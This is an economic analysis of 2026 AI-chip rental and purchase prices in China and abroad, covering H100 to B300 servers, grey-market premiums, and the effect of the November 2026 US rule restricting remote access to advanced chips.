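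The indices have sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the first quarter of 2026, Ornn's H100 rent fell to about 23% below its January level, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Over the same months, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range for one-year contracts rose from about $1.78 to $2.35, and its composite stayed at about $2.80. SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s as sold out from February, which makes a fall in short-term rents surprising. Perhaps the deals Ornn tracked that winter came from a small part of the market.

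UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's B200 rental price rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in early August, an increase of at most about 16%. Ornn's B200 index more than doubled between January and October. The extra two months explain little of the difference, because most of Ornn's rise had already happened by late April. Ornn started from a much lower price, about $3 if its early-March figure was the low point. Its index tracks completed deals, so it probably included low winter prices that platforms never advertised.

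### The rise outside China

In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the broadest comparison of GPU models, using Ornn's figures. Two news sites reported the figures differently.

| Chip | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, iXBT |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | slight | 9% |

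iXBT may have misread what it was reporting. Asianet Newsable also gives a range of 9% to 143%, but for something else: how far rents were above a line on which a chip loses its value evenly over six years. That line falls by about 13% between January and mid-October, which would turn a 35% rise for the H100 into a gap of about 55%. The explanation does not work for the H200, whose gap above a falling line should be larger than its rise. I­n either version the order is the same, with the H200 first and the A100 last. Andreessen Horowitz also has an interest in Ornn, since Newcomer reports that its cryptocurrency fund led the start-up's first funding round.

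Most of the rise came after the winter. The investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 rental price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The H200 went from 28 cents cheaper than the B200 to $1.80 cheaper over the same period, which implies that its price rose from about $2.03 to $3.15. H100 rents were fairly stable until early May and then climbed. H200 rents jumped again at the end of May, then fell by about a quarter, and were rising again in October.

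Demand was the main cause of the rise. SemiAnalysis describes AI laboratories renewing contracts on old H100 clusters, some at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, when the chip was new. Server makers also raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, which led some operators to delay or abandon new data centres and so tightened supply. Tunguz links the jumps in B200 rents to the release of new AI models, though major releases are now so frequent that some would coincide with price rises by chance.

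The H200's rental price rose more than the H100's, probably mostly because the H200 has more memory, which newer models need to serve many users at once.

How much a rise in Chinese rents shows about the controls depends on the chip. If the H200's rent in China had doubled since January, it would have risen by less than in the rest of the world. If the H100's rent there had risen by a third, it would only have matched the rise elsewhere. But American A100 rents hardly moved, so almost any increase in Chinese A100 rents in 2026 would be specific to China.

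### Chinese rents in dollars

SMM calculates the hourly rent per GPU by dividing a server's monthly rent by 5,760 (720 hours times eight GPUs). The table uses the same method and converts at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, about the rate in June. SMM's indices include 13% tax. Its dealers' quotes from mid-October include 6%, and the two quotes from 9 October are assumed to include 6% too.

| Eight-chip server, October 2026 | Yuan per month | Yuan per chip-hour | Dollars | Dollars before tax |
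|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, Pearl River Delta, index | 31,500 | 5.47 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| A100, Yangtze Delta, index, 13 October | 37,000 | 6.42 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| A100, Yangtze Delta, index, 9 October | 39,000 | 6.77 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| H100, index average | 82,500 | 14.32 | 2.11 | 1.86 |
| H100, one-year quote | 87,000 | 15.10 | 2.22 | 2.10 |
| H200, 128 servers leased | 127,000 | 22.05 | 3.24 | 3.06 |
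| H200, five-year quote | 132,000 | 22.92 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

The A100's monthly rent rose to 39,000 yuan in early October, and SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) treated the rise as a sign of tightening supply. It lasted only a few days. SMM's *A100 in the Yangtze River Delta drops 5.17%* put the average back at 37,000 yuan, and a dealer in the same region was offering a server for 34,000.

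H200 rents depend heavily on the version and the contract. In late September, servers with plug-in H200 cards cost 98,000 yuan a month on five-year terms, while those with board-mounted chips cost 120,000 to 125,000 for five years and 135,000 to 143,000 for three. SMM had reported a rent of 140,000 yuan in early August, so even the highest October quote was not a record. The 127,000 in the table is the best evidence, because a customer took the servers. Those servers and another batch of 256 were all taken within about a week.

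The H200 rents for 1.6 times as much as the H100, and customers seem to value the two chips in about that proportion. On 21 September SMM described a customer who wanted 16 H100 servers for three months and would accept ten H200 servers instead, which is also a ratio of 1.6.

### China against the United States

The average Chinese rent for an H100 was 32% below the American transaction index before tax and 23% below it including tax. But the Chinese rent includes a discount for commitment that the American index does not. In January, SemiAnalysis's one-year rents were about a third lower than its on-demand rents. Applying that discount to the American index of $2.74 gives $1.87, almost exactly the Chinese rent before tax.

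That probably overcorrects for contract length, because customers were competing for long contracts by the autumn. In north-west China, the one-year quote for an H100 server in October was only about 15% above the rent on four- and five-year contracts in August. One-year rents are the closest comparison. The Chinese quote of $2.10 before tax is 13% below $2.40, the middle of SemiAnalysis' range for April, and American rents rose after April. On comparable terms, an H100 was between slightly and about a quarter cheaper to rent in China.

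The result is similar for the A100. The median American cloud rent late in 2025 was about $1.38 per chip-hour, and Ornn's index has barely moved since. The Chinese rent of $0.84 is 39% lower before tax. If actual A100 deals are as far below advertised prices as H100 deals are, the discount shrinks to about 22%, and a longer commitment would explain part of the rest. The H200's American rent in October was about $5, if its rent began the year near the early-March level. China's $3.06 to $3.18 is well below that, but it is partly a price for five-year contracts, so the difference shows little.

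None of these comparisons shows that older chips rent for more in China. This is compatible with the Financial Times finding equal rents in June, because American H100 rents only started to climb in May and kept rising, while Chinese rents seem to have changed less. In April, TrendForce reported H100 server rents of 80,000 to 90,000 yuan in China, including rack costs. SMM's October range was 78,000 to 87,000 yuan, excluding hosting, so the underlying rent may have risen by perhaps a tenth. The Financial Times also compared websites, where small customers pay retail prices, while SMM covers whole servers that dealers often rent out by the dozen.

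The Chinese discount dates back to at least October 2024, and the bans and prosecutions since then have not removed it. That month, an H100 server in China rented for 75,000 yuan, or about $1.81 per chip-hour, roughly 10% less than SemiAnalysis' one-year American rents of $1.90 to $2.10. Two years later, the most comparable figures were $2.11 in China and $2.40 in America, the latter from April. China was therefore at least 12% cheaper, as its price still included tax.

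At 82,500 yuan, the current rent for an H100 server is also only 10% higher than during the glut of late 2024 and early 2025, and 31% to 54% lower than during the first boom in early 2024. World prices followed a similar path but reached their low later. One-year contracts were at $2.70 to $3.40 in early 2023, fell to a low of about $1.70 in October 2025, and were back at about $2.40 by April.

Rents may understate the shortage, because some customers could not find GPUs to rent even at high prices. SMM reports that a customer offering 100,000 yuan a month for H100s on a three-month lease in early September found none. Another raised its budget from about 71,000 yuan in July to 90,000 in September. SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a buyer in Beijing was bidding 88,000, slightly above the top of the index. SMM's *910B4 Breaks 20,000, H800 Hits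 New Low* notes that rents for single H100s fell, with fewer customers, so estimating the cost of a server from the rent of one chip would give too low a figure.

### Forty months of rent

On 15 September SMM reported an H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan ($500,000), equal to 40 months of rent at the highest monthly rate, 85,000 yuan. SMM warned that a single quote cannot show the level of the whole market. Other sellers that month asked 3.21 to 4.05 million yuan, or 38 to 48 months of rent. Other models give similar ratios. The last row uses the October transaction index and the median asking price for new H100 servers in Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*, $40,555 per chip.

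| Server | Price | Monthly rent | Months of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, China | 3.4 million yuan | 85,000 yuan | 40 |
| H200, China, early September | 5.45 million yuan | 130,000–140,000 yuan (bids) | 39–42 |
| H200, China, late September | 6 million yuan | 120,000–125,000 yuan (five years) | 48–50 |
| H200 with plug-in cards, China | 4.06 million yuan | 98,000 yuan (five years) | 41 |
| A100, China | 1.22 million yuan | 37,500 yuan | 33 |
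| New H100, outside China | $324,000 | $15,800 | 21 |

The early-September H200 figures come from SMM's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions*. The row for the world market assumes that the server is never idle. At the one-year rent of $2.40, the ratio would be 23 months, still only slightly more than half the Chinese ratio.

A high ratio means buyers expect the machine to keep earning for a long time. The Chinese H100 server brings in 876,000 yuan a year after running costs of about 144,000 yuan, or 26% of its price. If capital costs 10% a year, the buyer breaks even only if the server loses no more than 16% of its value annually. Outside China, at $2.40 an hour, the same calculation shows that a buyer can break even with an annual loss of about 35%. Chinese buyers may well be right to expect the server's value to fall more slowly, because the newer chips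 that would make an H100 obsolete are hard to obtain there.

Long contracts make buying a server less risky. In October a provider was asking 84,000 yuan a month for each of 128 H100 servers, fixed for five years, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Someone who paid 3.4 million yuan for a server and rented it out on those terms would earn about 10% a year even if the server were worthless at the end. But the tenant may stop paying if rents fall. Some H200 owners were asking for two months' deposit and two months' rent in advance, which would cover only four months of a five-year contract.

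The ratio also shows that supply is short in the sale market rather than the rental market. The H100 server's price was about 54% above the world asking price, or 36% if the quote included value-added tax, while its rent was below the American rent. Owners who bought in 2024 at around 2.3 million yuan can accept a rent of 85,000 yuan a month and recover their money in 27 months, before running costs. A buyer now has to find an owner willing to give up that income, or pay to smuggle a server in.

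The A100's ratio of price to monthly rent has changed the most. Late in 2025 traders priced an A100 server at about 200,000 yuan, just over five months of the current rent, compared with 33 months now. Rents have changed far too little to explain this. In September 2024 small Chinese providers charged about 5.4 yuan per chip-hour, only 16% less than SMM's October figure of 6.42. The 2025 price was therefore probably for a stripped-down server or for stock that few people wanted, so the sixfold increase is a poor measure of how much harder smuggling has become.

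## November 2026: the rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia or Singapore until the United States restricted such rentals in November 2026. By early December, asking prices in China for an eight-B300 server had reached about 22 million yuan ($3.2 million), nearly three times the June price. Meanwhile, B300 rents outside China fell, and data centres in Asia were looking for American customers. The rule could explain both the higher prices in China and the lower rents elsewhere, but both changes began before BIS announced it.

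### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two licence requirements that matter for prices. First, suppliers need a licence if they know that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives access to a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. Second, exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company or has an American parent.

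| | Data-centre licence | Country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Where | worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| Trigger | large amounts of computing power for Chinese companies | any shipment of controlled chips |
| Exempt | systems that only recommend products or content | American-owned customers, subject to reports |
| In force | 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Extra time | to 17 February 2027 for data centres that already had such customers | none |

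Shipments already on their way on 19 November have 30 days to arrive under the old rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) defines a "large amount" as more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an equivalent of about 750 H100s or H200s. By the same conversion, the threshold is about 2,400 A100s or about 214 B300s, which fill 27 servers. A Chinese start-up can therefore still rent a few dozen H100 servers abroad, but a laboratory needs a licence to rent enough capacity to train a large model. Any effect on rents should be stronger for the B300 than for older chips.

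Press accounts disagree about these terms. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* merges the two requirements into one, for data centres that are in the five countries and serve Chinese customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story, describes the worldwide part as still to come, although only data centres with existing Chinese customers have extra time. Law firms, including Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), add a further country, the United Arab Emirates, where only preapproved companies are exempt. The date of the announcement also varies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, but most reports give the 16th.

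Data centres have reason to act before February. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, because nothing is shipped to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited selling such services to Chinese companies. If that position holds, operators may be liable for past contracts as well as future ones.

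### Nvidia's own restrictions

Nvidia had begun to limit rentals to Chinese customers before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company's cloud partners abroad faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* (Kasanmascheff) reported that by 20 November Nvidia had also stopped shipping H200s to China, after limited deliveries under licence. That ended the small legal supply of older chips that Washington had approved a year earlier.

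About ten days after the rule came out, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries the Financial Times report, cites three people with knowledge of the matter, who did not know whether the halt was temporary. The halt seems to go further than the rule, which let suppliers apply for a licence or sell to American-owned customers. The halt does not cover Brazil. In the same week the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send the company goods covered by US export rules, as Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* explains.

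Some planned capacity may never open. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had intended to lease computing power to ByteDance. According to CNA, some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance may drop the deal.

These measures affect smuggling as well as renting. South-East Asian companies that order servers in bulk, such as those in the largest alleged smuggling cases, now need a licence. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

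The rule should therefore raise grey-market prices both by reducing the supply of smuggled servers and by leading companies that lose access to rented chips abroad to look for servers at home. A higher price alone cannot show which effect is larger.

### Twenty-two million yuan

A commentary on the website Freedom Bunker summarises the South China Morning Post's interviews with three Nvidia resellers in China. In early December an eight-B300 server cost around 22 million yuan. The price had held there for a few weeks and was up nearly 50% from about 15 million a few months earlier. One reseller said B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10% since mid-November, as more customers leased instead of buying.

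Other reporters heard similar prices. Downing reported a price of $2.8 million on 9 November. Ferreira reports that sellers in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei district quoted the Washington Post $3 million to $3.4 million. In June, traders quoted by the Financial Times had put the price at just over 8 million yuan ($1.18 million). The table converts the later quotes at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, so its yuan figures for November are estimates.

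| 2026 | Eight-B300 server in China | In dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A few months" before December | about 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | Freedom Bunker |
| 9 November | about 19 million yuan | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November | 20–23 million yuan | $3–3.4 million | Ferreira |
| Early December | about 22 million yuan | $3.2 million | Freedom Bunker |

These are all asking prices, and some of the sellers may have had nothing to sell. The New York Post found traders promoting B300 servers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but could not verify the listings. People in the trade warned the newspaper that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to the Hindustan Times. The Washington Post's first seller in Huaqiangbei made a few calls before naming a price, which suggests he was passing on someone else's offer. Several quotes of about $3 million may therefore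 come from the same few suppliers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

Supply is also limited. One Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through his channels, for sale or rent. Two others described delivery times of several weeks or more. When few servers change hands, prices can stay high simply because sellers have no reason to lower them.

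One loan gives evidence of prices that does not come from sellers. Bloomberg traced a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips to a Shanghai data centre, where a local firm had pledged it as security for a $14 million loan. That is about $194,000 per chip, according to Freedom Bunker, compared with $147,000 per chip for a B300 server in June. Lenders rarely lend more than their security is worth, so the bank probably valued the chips well above the June price. However, a 72-chip rack is a different product from an eight-chip server, with its own cooling and internal network, and the date of the loan is not public.

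Traders can earn a lot from very few servers at these prices. One trader told the New York Post that people in the business had made around $15 million a month from B300s and other AI chips. A trader who bought servers at $550,000 and sold them at $3 million would make about $15 million on six sales, before freight and other costs.

### Three American prices

The Chinese premium over the world price depends on which American price one uses. The New York Post reported $550,000 and the Washington Post $500,000 to $600,000. The South China Morning Post cited third-party listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on the server maker.

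The last column of the table shows the largest share of shipments a smuggler could lose and still break even, if handling costs $50,000 a server and there are no other penalties.

| American price | Chinese price of $3 million is | Price gap | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $550,000 | 5.5 times as high | 445% | 80% |
| $770,000 | 3.9 times as high | 290% | 73% |
| $1.2 million | 2.5 times as high | 150% | 58% |

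The same calculation gave a loss rate of 41% in April. Smuggling has therefore become more rewarding whichever of the three prices is used, although the size of the increase varies widely. If the Chinese quote includes 13% value-added tax, the multiples fall to 4.8, 3.4 and 2.2. Converting the 22 million yuan directly, to $3.2 million, raises them to 5.9, 4.2 and 2.7. Both adjustments change the multiples less than the choice of American price does.

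The lowest American price, the $550,000 that Reuters reported in April, is probably out of date because memory has been short all year. A server maker's quote may also apply only to customers who can wait months for delivery, whereas a third-party listing is more likely to be for a machine in stock. But the listings are asking prices too, and a $1.2 million server probably has more memory and networking than a basic one in Shenzhen. The best single figure is perhaps $770,000, the bottom of the range of listings.

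The trend also depends on which American price is used. In April the Chinese price was 1.85 times Reuters' American price. If the American price is still $550,000, that ratio has more than tripled since then. If the American price has risen to $1.2 million, the ratio has increased by only about 45%.

By late November, smugglers may no longer have been paying the American price. They buy many of their servers in Asia, where operators were trying to sell B300s they could no longer use for Chinese customers. Freedom Bunker reports, citing a Goldman Sachs note, that some sellers were offering discounts and faster delivery.

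### Falling rents and unwanted servers abroad

The clearest figure outside China comes from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. On its index, the B300's rent fell 7%, from $7.72 per chip-hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. That was still 58% more than the $4.55 of a year earlier. According to The Business Times, Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that cloud companies in Asia with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to place it with American buyers.

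Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing capacity and benefits when its index attracts attention. Many of the companies it tracks operate in the Asia-Pacific region, so its index should fall more than an American one if the weakness is mostly in Asia. Freedom Bunker also reported that none of the GPU rental indices on Bloomberg's terminals had dropped, which would fit that explanation.

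The Information reported a larger fall, of 30% to 40% within weeks, in multiyear rents for some advanced GPUs, as Chinese customers cancelled or postponed overseas reservations. The weakness seemed concentrated in South-East Asia and in the resale and rental markets. A data centre that has lost its main tenant and has loans to repay may accept a much lower rent than an American provider with a waiting list.

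SpaceX's price cut is weaker evidence. The company reportedly lowered spot rates for small B200 and B300 clusters from $15–15.50 per chip-hour to $10–12. The old rate was about twice Liquid Compute's index, and the new one is still at least 39% above it. SpaceX may have cut its rates because they were too high, and Freedom Bunker's summary of the Goldman Sachs note does not link the cut to Chinese customers.

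Servers were also coming up for resale. On 25 November CNBC reported that sellers had proposed deals for thousands of B300s since the rule came out. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) names one of CNBC's three sources as Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware. Duhamel said that one seller had given the rule as its reason for selling. According to the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*, two of the sources said the chips appeared to have been meant for data centres that would rent to Chinese companies. None of the sources identified a buyer.

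The few thousand chips on sale were probably no more than a few per cent of what Chinese companies rent abroad. Timothy Zhao, a Goldman Sachs analyst cited by Freedom Bunker, estimates that Chinese-linked AI work uses 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts in South-East Asia, or 15% to 25% of the region's active data-centre demand. If all of that work ran on eight-B200 servers drawing 14.3 kilowatts each, it would use 280,000 to 420,000 chips, or 640,000 to 960,000 H100-equivalents. This is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of a million rented abroad. More chips could go on sale when the 90 days run out in February.

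### How much the rule explains

Rents for the same chip rose nearly 10% in China and fell 7% elsewhere on Liquid Compute's index, which raised the ratio of Chinese to foreign rents by about 18%. The Chinese figure is one reseller's estimate, and the two periods do not match. Reports of a rise of almost 50% in China and falls of 7% to 40% elsewhere are a less fair comparison, because they set the price of buying a server in China over several months against rents abroad over a few weeks. The 40% fall also applies only to some long contracts.

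More than half of the increase in the purchase price came before the rule was announced, so the rule can't explain most of it. The price had risen from about 15 million yuan to about 19 million by 9 November, a week before the announcement, and it then reached 22 million. In early December the resellers said the price had been stable for several weeks, although Nvidia had halted shipments in the middle of that period.

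Buyers may have expected the rule, however. In July the US government had accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips through a facility in Thailand, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill to restrict remote access. Nvidia's quota then made renting abroad harder. The high price in early November, $2.8 million for a server, also makes more sense if buyers could not rent abroad or expected to lose that option soon. Renting eight B300s abroad for a year at $7.72 an hour each cost about $541,000. Owning the server cost about $1.14 million a year, assuming 10% interest, a 30% loss of value and $20,000 in running costs. Owning would have cost less than renting only if the server lost less than about 9% of its value a year.

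Rents abroad also began to fall before the announcement. Jain said the B300's rent declined during October, after rising steadily for most of a year. The 7% fall is measured from the end of October, so it includes about two weeks before the rule. Without a figure for the start of October, nobody can tell whether rents fell faster afterwards. The resale offers are better evidence of an effect, because a seller gave the rule as its reason for selling and the chips were intended for Chinese customers.

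Comparing rents in China with rents abroad does not isolate the rule's effect on China, because the rule also pushed capacity from Chinese tenants onto the foreign market. If rents abroad fell because of the rule, the widening gap includes its effects on both markets. The rise of nearly 10% in Chinese B300 rents is the best available guide to the rule's effect inside China in its first two weeks. The rise is modest, partly because many Chinese customers still have access to their chips abroad until February.

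Supply may tighten further before then. A trader told the New York Post that the chips now available in China could run out within two or three months, and that bringing in more would then probably be very hard. The Shenzhen reseller who had no B300s was offering H200s, H100s and A100s as the best alternatives. If a B300 server costs 22 million yuan, an H200 server is cheaper for its peak 8-bit rate at any price below 9.6 million. Sellers were asking 6 million in late September, so the price of older chips could rise a long way before they lost that advantage.

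## What a buyer in China can obtain at late-2026 prices

H200 servers offer more peak 8-bit computing per yuan than B300 servers, but memory and the links between chips often limit AI work more than the computing rate does. The B300 is the better buy for some of that work, even at 22 million yuan a server. Buyers who can afford neither can rent H800s, H20s, Huawei's Ascend chips or gaming cards.

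### Rents of the cheaper servers

The table gives monthly rents for eight-chip servers, and the rent per unit of computing rate and of memory. The H800 and Huawei rents are quotes that SMM reported in September, and the H20 rents are from SMM in October. The RTX 4090 rent is the July market rate from SMM (2026).

| Server | Rent per month | H100-equivalents per chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Yuan per H100-equivalent | Yuan per GB |
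|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 82,500 yuan ($12,100) | 1 | 80 | 10,300 | 129 |
| H800 | 69,000 yuan ($10,100) | 1 | 80 | 8,600 | 108 |
| H20, 96 GB | 43,000 yuan ($6,300) | 0.15 | 96 | 35,900 | 56 |
| H20, 141 GB | 59,000 yuan ($8,700) | 0.15 | 141 | 49,300 | 52 |
| Huawei 910C | 66,000 yuan ($9,700) | 0.76 | 128 | 10,900 | 64 |
| Huawei 910B | 20,000 yuan ($2,900) | 0.38 | 64 | 6,600 | 39 |
| RTX 4090 | 7,000 yuan ($1,000) | 0.33 | 24 | 2,600 | 36 |

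The Huawei rows are approximate. The 910C listing specifies "752T", the chip's 16-bit rate in trillions of operations per second, which is 76% of the H100's. A 910C combines two of the 910B's processors, so the table counts a 910B as half a 910C, although some versions of the 910B are slower. The 4090 rent must be for eight cards, since 7,000 yuan for one card would be about two thirds of an H100's rent.

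The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, rents for 16% less than the H100's index average and 21% less than a one-year H100 quote. According to SMM, it is the only Hopper chip whose rent kept falling, and its September quote was about 9% below an August contract. Perhaps this is because more customers now run models that need many chips working together, which makes the slower links a bigger disadvantage.

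H20 customers are mostly paying for memory. The two versions compute at the same rate, but the one with 47% more memory rents for 37% more. The 96 GB version rents for three and a half times as much as an H100 per H100-equivalent of compute, but less than half as much per gigabyte of memory. Although the quotes for the two versions come from different regions, other rents for the 96 GB version, between 41,000 and 46,000 yuan, would give a similar result.

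The RTX 4090 is the cheapest way to rent computing power, at a quarter of the H100's rent per unit of peak computing speed. But eight of them have 192 GB of memory, and a model with 300 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each needs 300 GB. The card also lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, so it suits small models and work that splits easily into independent pieces.

SMM reported in August that the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia designed for China, had a "unit price" of 73,700 yuan (about $10,800) after supply jumped. This is probably the purchase price of one card rather than a rent. It is about a quarter of the per-chip price of a new server with 96 GB H20s.

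### One unit for unlike chips

SMM's composite index expresses rents in a Standard Computing Unit, defined as one H100 in a server of eight. The index covers H100s, A100s, H20s, Huawei 910Bs and RTX 4090s, but SMM did not publish the conversion factors.

Converted by peak rate, an hour of H100-equivalent computing costs about 3.6 yuan on RTX 4090s, 9 on 910Bs, 14 on H100s, 20 on A100s and 50 on H20s. Converting by memory instead would make the H100 the most expensive of the five chips. The simple average of these peak-rate prices is 19.5 yuan, close to the 18.27 that SMM published for 13 October. SMM may therefore be converting in roughly this way, though other combinations of factors and weights would produce the same number. An index built this way would rise whenever H20s gained weight in it, even if no rent had changed.

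Epoch AI introduced another unit, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that it accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as computing rate. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. A coding agent that has spent hours on one project makes requests like these. The system has to keep the whole context in memory and reread it for every token it writes, so memory size and speed matter more than in a short conversation.

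By this index, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s. The GB300 is the version of the B300 that Nvidia installs 72 to a rack, and the B300's peak 8-bit rate is only 2.3 times the H200's. The index also counts Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

The eightfold figure comes from a model of the hardware and does not account for how mature the software is. In a check with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the speed that the index predicted. The ratio is still eight if H200s fall equally short of their predicted speed, but drops to about four if they reach it.

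Benchmarks that replay real coding sessions also favour the newer chip. The context grows with each step of a session and the system serves most of it from cache, so results depend on cache capacity and data movement between servers as well as raw chip speed, according to SemiAnalysis. On one such test, NVIDIA advertises up to 15 times an H200's output per megawatt for the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. These are the vendor's best cases, and they compare output per unit of power rather than per chip. A plausible cause of the larger gain for Kimi K3 is that the model does not fit in the memory of eight H200s. It needs about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter and they have about 1,130 GB, so it must run across two or more servers over a slower network.

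The choice of unit also changes how fast the world's stock of chips seems to be growing. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, contrasts that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in peak computing capacity. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips made up half the world's peak capacity but 73% of its capacity for long agentic tasks. A country that relies on Hopper chips is therefore further behind on these tasks than its total in H100-equivalents suggests. This applies to China's smuggled stock, since most of the chips that arrived in 2024 were probably Hoppers. The gap should be smaller for training and short requests, which depend more on computing rate.

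### What 100 million yuan buys

Suppose a Chinese company has 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) to spend on servers. The Chinese prices in the table are asking prices for an H100 server in September, a complete used A100 server in October and a B300 server in early December. The prices outside China are the median asking price for new H100s and the low end of recent listings for B300 servers. There is no good current American price for a used A100 server, so the table uses $100,000, about what a new one cost in early 2023. If used ones are now cheaper, a buyer abroad could buy more than the table shows.

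| Server | Price in China | Chips for 100 million yuan | H100-equivalents | Price outside China | Chips for the same money | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.16 million yuan ($171,000) | 690 | 217 | $100,000 | 1,176 | 371 |
| H100 | 3.4 million yuan ($500,000) | 235 | 235 | $324,000 | 363 | 363 |
| B300 | 22 million yuan ($3.2 million) | 36 | 83 | $770,000 | 153 | 347 |

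These figures allow fractions of a server. In practice the buyer could get four B300 servers and have 12 million yuan left, enough for three H100 servers.

Measured by peak rate, the Chinese buyer gets 59% of what the money would buy abroad in A100s, 65% in H100s and 24% in B300s. The B300 share would be 17% at an American price of $550,000 and 37% at $1.2 million. The A100s and H100s provide about the same capacity, but at the servers' rated power the A100s would draw about 560 kilowatts and the H100s about 300. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $230,000 (1.5 million yuan) a year, which is small compared with the purchase price.

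Outside China, newer chips have been better value for large customers. Epoch AI calculates that GB300s sold in the last quarter of 2025 provided 2.3 times as much peak computing per dollar as H100s and H200s. In China, the premium on Blackwell chips has reversed the ranking on this measure. At the prices in the table, a buyer there gets 2.8 times as much peak computing per yuan from H100s as from B300s.

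Epoch's inference index reverses the comparison again. At 6 million yuan a server, the company could buy 133 H200s. If the 36 B300s each did the work of about eight H200s, they would match 291 H200s. That estimate favours the B300, because Epoch rated the chip in a rack where 72 of them share fast links, and a grey-market server has eight. But a B300 costs 3.7 times as much as an H200, so it is the better buy for long agentic tasks if it does the work of more than 3.7 H200s.

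The buyer abroad would have 153 B300s, equivalent to about 1,220 H200s by the same index. If the Chinese company could obtain only H200s, it would have 11% of that capacity for long agentic tasks, compared with 38% when measured by peak 8-bit rate. Even if each B300 were equivalent to only four H200s, the Chinese company would have 22% of the capacity for long agentic tasks.

Renting narrows the gap between the two buyers. At the one-year quote of 87,000 yuan a month per server, 100 million yuan rents about 96 H100 servers (766 chips) in China for a year. At SemiAnalysis's American rate for April, $2.40 per chip-hour, the same amount rents about 700 chips. American rents have risen since, so the Chinese company would get at least as many chips for its money, provided it could find 96 servers.

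### Small lots and failed bids

SMM's index gives the rent for one server, delivered within two weeks with a basic internet connection. A company training a large model needs hundreds or thousands of servers in one place, joined by a fast internal network. SMM reports that one firm seeking 16 H200 servers to train a 300-billion-parameter model specified eight 400-gigabit network cards for each server. The firm also asked for round-the-clock maintenance but did not mention a price.

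These are the larger lots that SMM reported in late summer and autumn, with some smaller ones for comparison.

| Chip | Servers | Chips | Monthly rent per server | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, 96 GB | 2 | 16 | 43,000 yuan | on offer |
| H100, one year | 4 | 32 | 87,000 yuan | on offer |
| H100, Beijing | 16–32 | 128–256 | 88,000 yuan | a buyer's bid |
| H100, five years | 128 | 1,024 | 84,000 yuan | in negotiation |
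| H200 | 128 | 1,024 | 127,000 yuan | leased |
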